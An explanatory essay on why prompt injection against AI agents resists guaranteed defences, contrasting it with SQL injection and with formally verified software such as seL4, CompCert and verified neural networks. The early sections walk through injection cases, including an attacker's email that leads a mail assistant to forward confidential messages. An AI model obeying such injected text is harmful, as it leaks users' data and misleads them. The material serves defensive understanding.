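# Why AI agents are hard to verify, and what that means for defences against prompt injection

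## Language-model agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending email, editing files or running code. The language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software turns some of that text into actions and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. Agents now browse the web, write programs and manage correspondence, and much of that work involves reading text written by strangers.

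Prompt injection attacks exploit this. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it, and the text causes the agent to act against the wishes of its user or of the operator who set it up. For example, an agent that sorts mail may leak a document or help pay a false invoice.

Attackers have used a similar attack against databases since the 1990s, and engineers found a remedy that works whatever the attacker types. Nobody has found one for language models, so developers judge their defences mostly by testing, which covers only the attacks tried. Until an attack succeeds, it is hard to know how much to trust such a defence, and the difficulty begins with how an agent handles text.

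### The agent loop

Consider an email assistant that can read its user's inbox and send messages from the user's address. The user asks it to summarise twenty new messages. Colleagues, shops and friends wrote nineteen of them, and an attacker wrote the other.

The assistant runs in a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the loop into six steps, which look like this for the inbox:

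1. The software assembles the model's input from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request for a summary.
2. Some agents look up further documents in a database and add them. The email assistant has no need to.
3. Many models write out some intermediate reasoning about what to do next.
4. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its settings. Here it requests the new messages in the inbox.
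5. The software carries out the call and fetches the twenty messages.
6. The software adds the text of the messages to the model's input, and the loop goes round again.

On the second pass, the operator's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email are all in one sequence of tokens. Separators mark where each part begins, but the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. That output should be a summary, but if the attack works, it is another tool call. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a call that forwards confidential messages to the attacker. The call then reaches the action boundary, the point at which ordinary software decides whether to carry out a tool call. Because the call has the right format and comes from the user's own assistant, the software sends the mail unless a programmer has added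 a further check.

The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a password or a flaw in the mail program. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that this kind of theft also requires an assistant that can do three things: read text from strangers, reach private data and communicate with the outside. An assistant that could read mail only from known senders, or write only to approved recipients, would be much harder for this attacker to exploit, but also less useful.

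Prompt injection attacks on inboxes now occur outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which a single message carried a conventional lure for the human recipient and a second text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The second text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, so even an assistant that cannot send anything can harm its user through a misleading summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

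OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, found by outside researchers, that could get ChatGPT to send an employee's personal details to an outside party when the user asked it to research the day's mail. In testing, the attack worked on 50% of attempts. That figure applies to one email, one request and a 2025 version of the product. The programmer and blogger Willison has noted in his running log of the subject that models have since become much harder to attack in this way, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

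The loop also explains why a user may notice nothing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as, among other things, a system that people oversee much less often than it acts. A user who asks for a summary sees the summary, but not the tool calls made along the way unless the designer has chosen to show them.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

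Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could make the model do something other than translate it. In those early cases, the attacker typed straight into the application, which security researchers now call direct injection. Today, for example, a customer might talk a shop's AI support agent into a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The attacker is then the user, and the victim is the shop, which is the agent's operator.

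In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a different kind of attack, which they named indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text in a web page, a document or an email and waits for somebody else's agent to retrieve it, without ever using the application directly. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools, and they named email assistants as a likely target. The twentieth message in the inbox is an indirect injection, and the person it harms is the agent's honest user.

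Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to make a model produce something that its developer has ruled out, such as instructions for making a drug. The user is the attacker, and the attack doesn't require text from a third party. The line between jailbreaking and direct injection is blurred, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts some jailbreaks as injections. The difference matters in practice for the email assistant, because a provider can respond to a jailbreak by refusing the request or closing the user's account. Neither response works in the inbox case, where the user's request is legitimate and the attacker has no account with the provider.

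### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a careless programmer builds a website that looks up a customer's account balance by pasting whatever the visitor typed as a name into a line of SQL. The database receives one string and interprets all of it, so if a visitor types SQL commands instead of a name, the database executes them.

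The remedy is the parameterised query. The program first sends the query with a gap in it, as in this example from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for software developers:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The program sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. By then it has fixed what the query does, so the database can only compare the value with the names it holds. If a visitor types commands, the database looks for a customer whose name is that exact text and finds nobody. According to OWASP, the database will distinguish code from data "regardless of what user input is supplied", so no one has to foresee or recognise the attack.

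The guarantee covers only the structure of the query. If the website does not check who is asking, a visitor can still enter another customer's name and read that customer's balance. But the guarantee is complete within that limit, and in 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with two such fields, but injections placed in the data field still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had concluded that separate channels were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

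A language model has no stage at which it fixes the instruction before the data arrives. Developers label each part of the input as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give each part its proper weight. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and their effect on the output is learned rather than enforced by a separate mechanism.

To measure how well the labels work, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. When they applied it to text whose style disagreed with its label, it mostly identified the source that the style suggested rather than the one on the label. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether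 attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025), one such attempt, tests models on 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a piece of data. The experimenters insert an unrelated instruction into either the instruction or the data, and a model scores well if it follows the insertions in the instruction and ignores those in the data. A high score would be valuable, but it would still be a frequency measured over a set of examples, whereas the separation in a parameterised database query does not depend on examples.

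Separating instructions from data might not be enough, even if someone achieved it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email is dangerous if that statement is false, but an assistant that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals.

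### The confused deputy

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

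The phrase adapts an older idea from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, on a computer that many customers shared. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The customer had no right to alter that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

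Hardy argued that the problem was that the compiler drew authority from both the customer and the staff, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. His solution was to use capabilities, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a key to the output file, and the compiler uses its own key only for the statistics. A customer who has no key to the billing records cannot provide one.

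The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the user's authority over the inbox while it processes text from someone who has none. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the same pattern in a purchasing agent whose broad permissions let an intruder change contracts and approve payments.

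But the two deputies differ, and the word "inherently" refers to that difference. The compiler wrote its statistics in one part of its code and the debugging notes in another, so a programmer could attach the right key in each place. A language model has no such separate places, because the same computation over the same tokens produces both the tool call that the user wanted and the one that the attacker wanted. So David C holds that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the harm it does, which leaves a residual risk for somebody to accept or decline.

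It is a fact that these models have no built-in boundary, but the claim that training will never produce a dependable substitute is a prediction. David C words it as one, writing that injection "may never be totally mitigated". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported a similar statement from OpenAI that some attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay. Better training has lowered the success rate of attacks but, unlike the parameterised query, it has not given us a reason to believe that the rate is zero.

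### Four kinds of defence

Developers defend agents in four ways, and most products combine several of them.

Developers can instruct the model to disregard commands in retrieved text and train it to rank the operator's and the user's instructions above anything a tool returns. They can add an input filter that blocks or rewrites suspicious text before the model reads it, although OpenAI warns that recognising a well-made injection amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. They can use ordinary software to refuse certain tool calls whatever the model has produced. An email assistant, for example, might be unable to write to any address outside the user's contacts. They can also ask a human to confirm a risky step before the software carries it out.

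Published defences cover most of this range. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 11 propose filters, 7 propose changing the wording or layout of the prompt, 4 propose retraining the model, and 3 propose monitoring its internal activity for signs of an attack. The remaining 16 propose checking or limiting what the agent does.

The first two kinds of defence change how often the model goes wrong. A restriction on actions does not change that frequency, but it limits the damage, and because it is ordinary code, engineers can reason about it in ways they cannot reason about the model. Human confirmation depends on the human paying attention. Anthropic tested this on 1,053 paid developers using its programming agent, Claude Code, by replacing one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, as Willison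 reported in August 2026, while the company's automatic check would have blocked 89%.

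## What it takes to verify ordinary software

An engineer could limit the email assistant to a fixed list of recipients with a few lines of ordinary code. Like the parameterised query, this code can have a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker writes. That guarantee comes from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification on every input the proof covers.

Verifying a program requires a specification, a model and a proof. The specification states exactly what the program must always or never do. The model is a mathematical description of what the program does when it runs, derived from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. The proof shows that no behaviour the model allows can break the specification. For all but the smallest programs, engineers write the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker checks every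 step.

### Testing some inputs and proving all of them

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed how few of the possible inputs this can cover. His university had a machine that could multiply two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken it more than 10,000 years. A chip that performed a billion multiplications a second would need only about seven months, but today's chips multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing every pair of those at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

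The multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that anyone who tests a mechanism as a black box, without using knowledge of how it works inside, can only sample its behaviour, and that a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. His famous corollary was that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

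The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the remark. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all, which amounts to a proof. This is practical for a function that reads a single byte, which has 256 possible values, but not for one that reads an email.

Dijkstra also thought that size made the problem worse. If each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly p^N. A program with 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct. He proposed using a program's internal structure, rather than treating it as a black box, to reason about all the cases that nobody could test.

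### A proof about a list of recipients

The restriction on the email assistant might look like this in the programming language Python:

```python
APPROVED = frozenset({"ana@example.com", "ben@example.com"})

def send_if_approved(recipient, message):
    if recipient in APPROVED:
        deliver(recipient, message)
    else:
        record_refusal(recipient)
```

The first line sets up the list of approved addresses. The function `deliver` hands a message to the mail system, and `record_refusal` writes a line in a log.

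**Specification.** For every recipient r and every message m, if running `send_if_approved(r, m)` delivers mail to an address, that address is on the list.

Two rules of Python are enough for the model. The condition `r in APPROVED` is true exactly when r equals one of the addresses on the list. An `if` statement runs only its first branch when the condition is true and only its second when it is false.

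**Proof.** Take any r and any m. Either r is on the list or it is not.

- If r is on the list, the condition is true and only the first branch runs. It makes one delivery, to r, which is on the list.
- If r is not on the list, the condition is false and only the second branch runs. It delivers nothing, so it cannot break the specification.

There is no third case, so the specification holds for every r and every m.

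Two cases cover an unlimited number of inputs because the program treats all inputs within each case alike, which anyone can confirm by reading the code. The argument does not depend on the contents of the message m, so an attacker can write anything in it without changing where it can go.

Attempting a proof can also expose a bug. Suppose the programmer had checked only whether the recipient string *contained* an approved address. A string with one approved and one unapproved address would pass the check, and the first case of the proof would fail because the delivery could go to an address that isn't on the list. A tester who tried only single addresses might never notice the bug.

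An assistant will call this function many times, and Dijkstra used mathematical induction to reason about repetition. Before the first call, no unlisted address has received mail. If that is true before any given call, the two cases above show that it is still true afterwards, so it remains true however many calls there are. A statement that every step of a program preserves is called an invariant, and much of the work in larger proofs goes into invariants.

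The result is narrow, because the function might still send Ben's private letters to Ana, and a function that never sent anything would also meet the specification. The proof also assumes that `deliver` sends only to the address it receives, that `record_refusal` sends no mail, and that no other code changes the list or calls `deliver` directly. In a real product, engineers would have to establish each assumption separately.

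### The seL4 kernel

The same method works for much larger programs, but it takes a lot of work. The kernel of an operating system has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof of this kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The kernel, also called seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof runs to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

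The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification sets out what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the kernel's C code, which the team translated into the proof checker's logic using a mathematical account of the C language. They proved that each lower level *refines* the one above it, meaning that for every step the lower level can take, the upper level has a matching step. The C code therefore cannot do anything the abstract specification does not allow.

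The theorem holds whether a user program is "benign, buggy, or malicious", because the team's model lets the program change the parts of the machine open to it in any way. If the proof's assumptions hold, no user program can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists other common errors that the proof rules out, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

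The work also uncovered many bugs. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification revealed another 144. The earlier stage, which linked the two specifications, had led to some 500 changes in them, about half of which related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler were correct, and left out the code that starts the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, so counted 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) extended the proof to the machine instructions, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

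seL4 is now in commercial use. According to Heiser (2026), in a later article also titled *seL4*, it runs in electric cars made by NIO and in national security systems, and its proofs have grown to well over a million lines. They still cover only configurations that use a single processor core. Heiser also points out that seL4 controls access through capabilities, the remedy that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy.

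### Random testing of the CompCert compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program should. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that the proof took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler. Researchers could measure what difference the proof made because it did not cover all of CompCert and many other compilers have no proof at all.

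*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

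Csmith also found errors in CompCert, but only in certain parts. Six of the mistranslations came from the front end, which reads the source program and was not verified. Two further bugs came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that the processor could not represent, although the next tool in the chain caught them. Csmith found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, which does most of the optimisation, although it found bugs in that part of every other compiler it tested.

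CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had found mistranslations in every other compiler tested, but could find none in the development version of CompCert after about six years of processor time. As Dijkstra's remark implies, testing cannot show that there are none, but the contrast with the other compilers is good evidence that the proof explains CompCert's better result.

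A case from 2026 followed the same pattern. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in the language Lean and proved the new version correct (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). One of its theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that an AI agent ran the program 105 million times on automatically generated inputs to look for faults. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had proved anything, and a buffer overflow in the supporting software that all Lean programs use. The compression theorem could not have prevented the crash, because it only covers data that the library compressed itself, and an attacker can supply an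 archive made some other way.

### Why Rice's theorem does not rule this out

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that seems to make verifying software impossible. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The rule about recipients shows why. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever send mail to an unlisted address could also tell whether any program P eventually finishes. We would write a new program that first runs P with its access to email switched off and then sends a message to an unlisted address. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P finishes. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936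 that no procedure can solve, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that must work on all programs, but an engineer needs a proof about only one. The proof for the recipient list took two cases, although no general checker could settle the same question for every program. The theorem also allows tools that sometimes give up, or that reject some safe programs along with the unsafe ones. In projects such as seL4, people look for the proof, and a proof checker mechanically confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

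If nobody can find a proof, the engineers can change the program. Dijkstra recommended this in *On the reliability of programs*. He wanted programmers to restrict themselves to "intellectually manageable programs", whose correctness they could establish without excessive reasoning. He was not looking for methods to prove things about arbitrary programs that somebody else had already written.

To make their kernel easier to verify, the seL4 team ran device drivers outside it and left decisions about allocating memory to other programs. They also kept interrupts mostly disabled while the kernel was running, so that few outside events could break into an operation halfway through. Heiser says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Verification is therefore most practical for small programs designed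 for it, and a trained neural network is neither small nor designed to be verified.

### What a proof takes for granted

Even a correct proof can fail to protect anyone if its assumptions are false. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind its proofs. The hardware must behave as the model predicts, so the theorem no longer applies to a machine if a cosmic ray changes a value in its memory. Several hundred lines of assembly code must be correct, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak also leaves out timing, so secrets might still leak through how long an operation takes.

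The proof checker could also contain a bug, and the logic itself could be inconsistent. The project considers both much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions about hardware and unverified code. The part of the checker that users must trust is small by design, and a separate program can recheck the proof.

Dijkstra had already met a version of this objection. Critics told him that his proofs assumed perfect arithmetic, which no real computer has. He replied that a programmer should state exactly which properties the proof needs. His proof of a short division program, for example, needed exact whole-number arithmetic only between zero and twice the number to be divided. Somebody could then check whether a particular machine provided that. Engineers can likewise use the assumptions behind seL4 to see where to look for the remaining faults. They can also shorten the list of assumptions,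 as they did when they removed the compiler from it.

The specification can also be wrong, which is harder to deal with. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might call their result a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They accept the point but answer that the abstract specification is a third the length of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can examine it more easily. The team has also proved that the specification has desirable properties, such as keeping one program's data confidential from another.

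However, Heiser notes that nobody can prove a specification captures everything people expect of a system, because those expectations are informal. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". If someone adds an attacker's address to the approved list by mistake, the proof about `send_if_approved` still holds, but the attacker receives the mail.

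### Most software has no proof

Few programs have a proof like seL4's. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes that formal verification is uncommon in industry, even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. He calculates that each line of seL4 required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, and he thinks that for most systems the bugs cost less than the proofs would. Heiser estimates that mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults. An ordinary email program probably has no proof either. People who contrast language models with verified software are therefore using a standard that engineers can meet but usually don't.

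Verified code is nevertheless spreading. Lean (2026) lists a privacy component in Amazon's cloud service, which has a proof of more than 12,000 lines, and continuing work on Microsoft's main cryptographic library. AI is also making proofs easier to produce. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to prove theorems from seL4. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers gave whole theorems to general-purpose coding agents and got better results than earlier specialised systems had.

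Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses for a language model, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People can therefore trust an accepted proof without trusting the model that wrote it. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification, where someone still has to decide what the program should do and there is no such check.

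## In what sense an AI agent is a black box

People often say that nobody can verify a language model because it is a black box. They may mean that they have no access to the model's internals, that nobody can make sense of those internals, or that the agent's behaviour depends on things outside the model. Removing one of these obstacles can leave the others in place.

### Three meanings of the phrase

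The company that runs the email assistant probably rents its language model from a developer. It sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, but never receives the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the weights and every intermediate result, and train the model further. This kind of opacity depends on who is examining the model, since the developer has the weights.

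The developer's staff, by contrast, can look up any weight, but they cannot tell from the weights why the assistant forwarded a message. A programmer can point to the line in `send_if_approved` that gives the condition for sending. But billions of weights in a large language model may contribute to a single token, and nobody can point to the ones that amount to a rule about recipients.

The assistant's behaviour also depends on its environment: the mail that arrives, the results its tools return and any notes saved from earlier sessions. Even someone who understood the model completely could not predict what the assistant will do next week without knowing next week's mail. Ordinary programs depend on their inputs too, but the proof about the recipient list covered every possible message. A changing environment is a serious obstacle mainly when nobody can reason about all the inputs at once.

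### Why randomness is a separate matter

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same email can therefore cause a leak on one run and a harmless summary on the next. This randomness makes testing more laborious, but it isn't why the model is opaque. A program that simulates a die is also random, yet its code is enough to prove that it always gives a whole number from one to six. And if an operator removes the randomness from a language model by always taking the most probable token, the model's output is still just as hard to explain.

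A developer who wants identical outputs must also fix the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference could change which one ranks higher.

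### If the developer published the weights

Suppose the developer published the weights of the assistant's model, switched off random sampling and fixed the order of the sums. What could anyone then prove?

Running the model on a single input proves what it does with that input. A user who suspected that one email had caused a leak could replay the session with and without that email, provided someone had kept everything the tools returned. The replay would be valuable after an incident, but it wouldn't show how the model handles emails that nobody had tried.

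In principle, they could also try every input, because a model can only process a limited number of tokens at once, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. If the attacker's email is just 100 tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible emails, whereas Dijkstra's multiplier had fewer than 10¹⁷ possible inputs. A proof would have to cover enormous groups of emails together, as the proof about the recipient list did with its two cases.

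No general procedure can be relied on to find such groups. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that compute how much each token should draw on the others. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that, for some idealised transformers with no limit on input length, no algorithm can always decide whether some input leads to a given result. Limiting the length makes the question decidable, but the answer may still take far too long to compute. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that, for idealised transformers that store each number with fixed precision, any algorithm that decides whether the transformer accepts at least one text needs, under standard assumptions, a worst-case time that grows doubly exponentially with the transformer's size. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can also be doubly exponentially long.

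Like Rice's theorem, these results do not rule out a proof about a particular case. Researchers have proved properties of particular neural networks, starting with very small ones.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for the onboard computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together these took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

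Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice somewhere between the tested cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that it would not. One property they tried to prove was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Their program searches for an input that breaks the property. Showing that none exists proves the property for every input in those ranges.

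The network's 300 ReLU nodes make it hard to verify. Each node computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once the sign of every sum is fixed, the problem is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method can solve efficiently. But each node has two cases, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends simplex so that it can put off splitting a node into its two cases, and in practice most nodes never had to be split.

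Katz and colleagues proved the property above for all 42 networks to which it applied, in less than eight hours of computing. Another search found an input for which a network's advice disagreed with the original table, and a third search ran out of time. They also found that 35 networks broke a rule about when "clear of conflict" could receive the worst score. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so in that case the specification needed correcting.

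They also showed that verifying ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns a well-known kind of logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every condition. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for each alternative that holds and 0 for each that does not. A network with one ReLU node can then compute

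`1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))`

which is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. With n conditions, the network does this n times and adds up the results. Asking whether its output can ever equal n is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that this is possible. The aircraft networks were easier than the worst case.

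The proofs cover only the advice. To show that following it prevents a collision, someone would also have to model how both aircraft move. Researchers call this closed-loop verification, and an agent would need something similar, because each tool call changes what the model reads next. The program also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a correct result.

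### What verifiers could attempt by 2026

Many later tools start with the range of each input and calculate a range for each node, layer by layer. They succeed if the final range excludes every bad output. The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The next layer computes x + y and x − y, which both lie between −2 and 2. The last layer adds these together, which gives 2x, so the true range of the output is −2 to 2. But a tool that has kept only the ranges must allow for both values being 2 at once, so it calculates a range of −4 to 4. Such errors can grow quickly with each layer. Better tools keep track of how each value depends on the original inputs, and split the problem into cases when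 the ranges are still too wide.

These tools compete every year on a common set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, in which second place went to a tool that its makers had built with an AI coding agent in two months. The problems show what researchers now consider worth attempting, though not what the tools managed to prove:

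| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Limits on the class when 30 input numbers vary |
| Aircraft collision networks | 13,000 | Correct advice in stated situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class when each pixel value of a picture changes by at most 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small changes to a picture |
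| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for the larger of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, so existing methods can fully answer at least some questions about networks with millions of parameters (here, essentially the weights).

Leading developers mostly keep the size of their language models secret, but OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, an old model from 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers.

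The number of parameters is only part of the difference. If only one pixel of a picture can change, there is little to search, however large the network is. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers deliberately limited their size, and also replaced one standard component, to make verification easier. Most of the image properties also concern small changes to one picture at a time. An attacker who writes an email, however, can choose every word, and nobody has stated exactly what the assistant must never do in response.

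More hardware would help with some of this. In a memory test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a layer with about a billion weights took 4 gigabytes to store, but calculating its ranges took about 27. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. But extra processors do not stop the number of cases from growing exponentially.

### Proofs built on an explanation of the model

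If computing power alone cannot check every case, understanding how the model works might reduce the number of cases to check. Dijkstra proposed this for ordinary programs, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried it on transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out.

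They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had a single layer and lacked some of the usual parts. All of them turned out to work in much the same way: the transformer gives far more weight to larger numbers, and copies the number with the most weight to its output. Gross and colleagues then proved lower limits on the transformers' accuracy, using more or less of this explanation:

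| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the transformer on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Divides the transformer into three parts and checks each exhaustively | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the whole explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of millions, but it also lowered the accuracy the proof could guarantee. This is because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A valid proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, even if they do little harm in practice. In some versions of the proof, this assumption reduced the guaranteed accuracy almost to zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the irregularities do not add up. If they are right, some true statements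 about a network may have no proof short enough to be useful.

A defence against prompt injection also needs a stronger guarantee than average accuracy. These transformers have 16.8 million possible inputs, so an accuracy of 99.92% leaves about 13,000 mistakes, which an attacker can look for.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since obtained useful proofs for transformers that do slightly harder tasks, namely modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and some related operations. It says the main bottleneck for larger models is that each proof has to be written by hand. That bottleneck may ease as AI agents get better at writing proofs, but writing proofs faster would not remove the irregularities.

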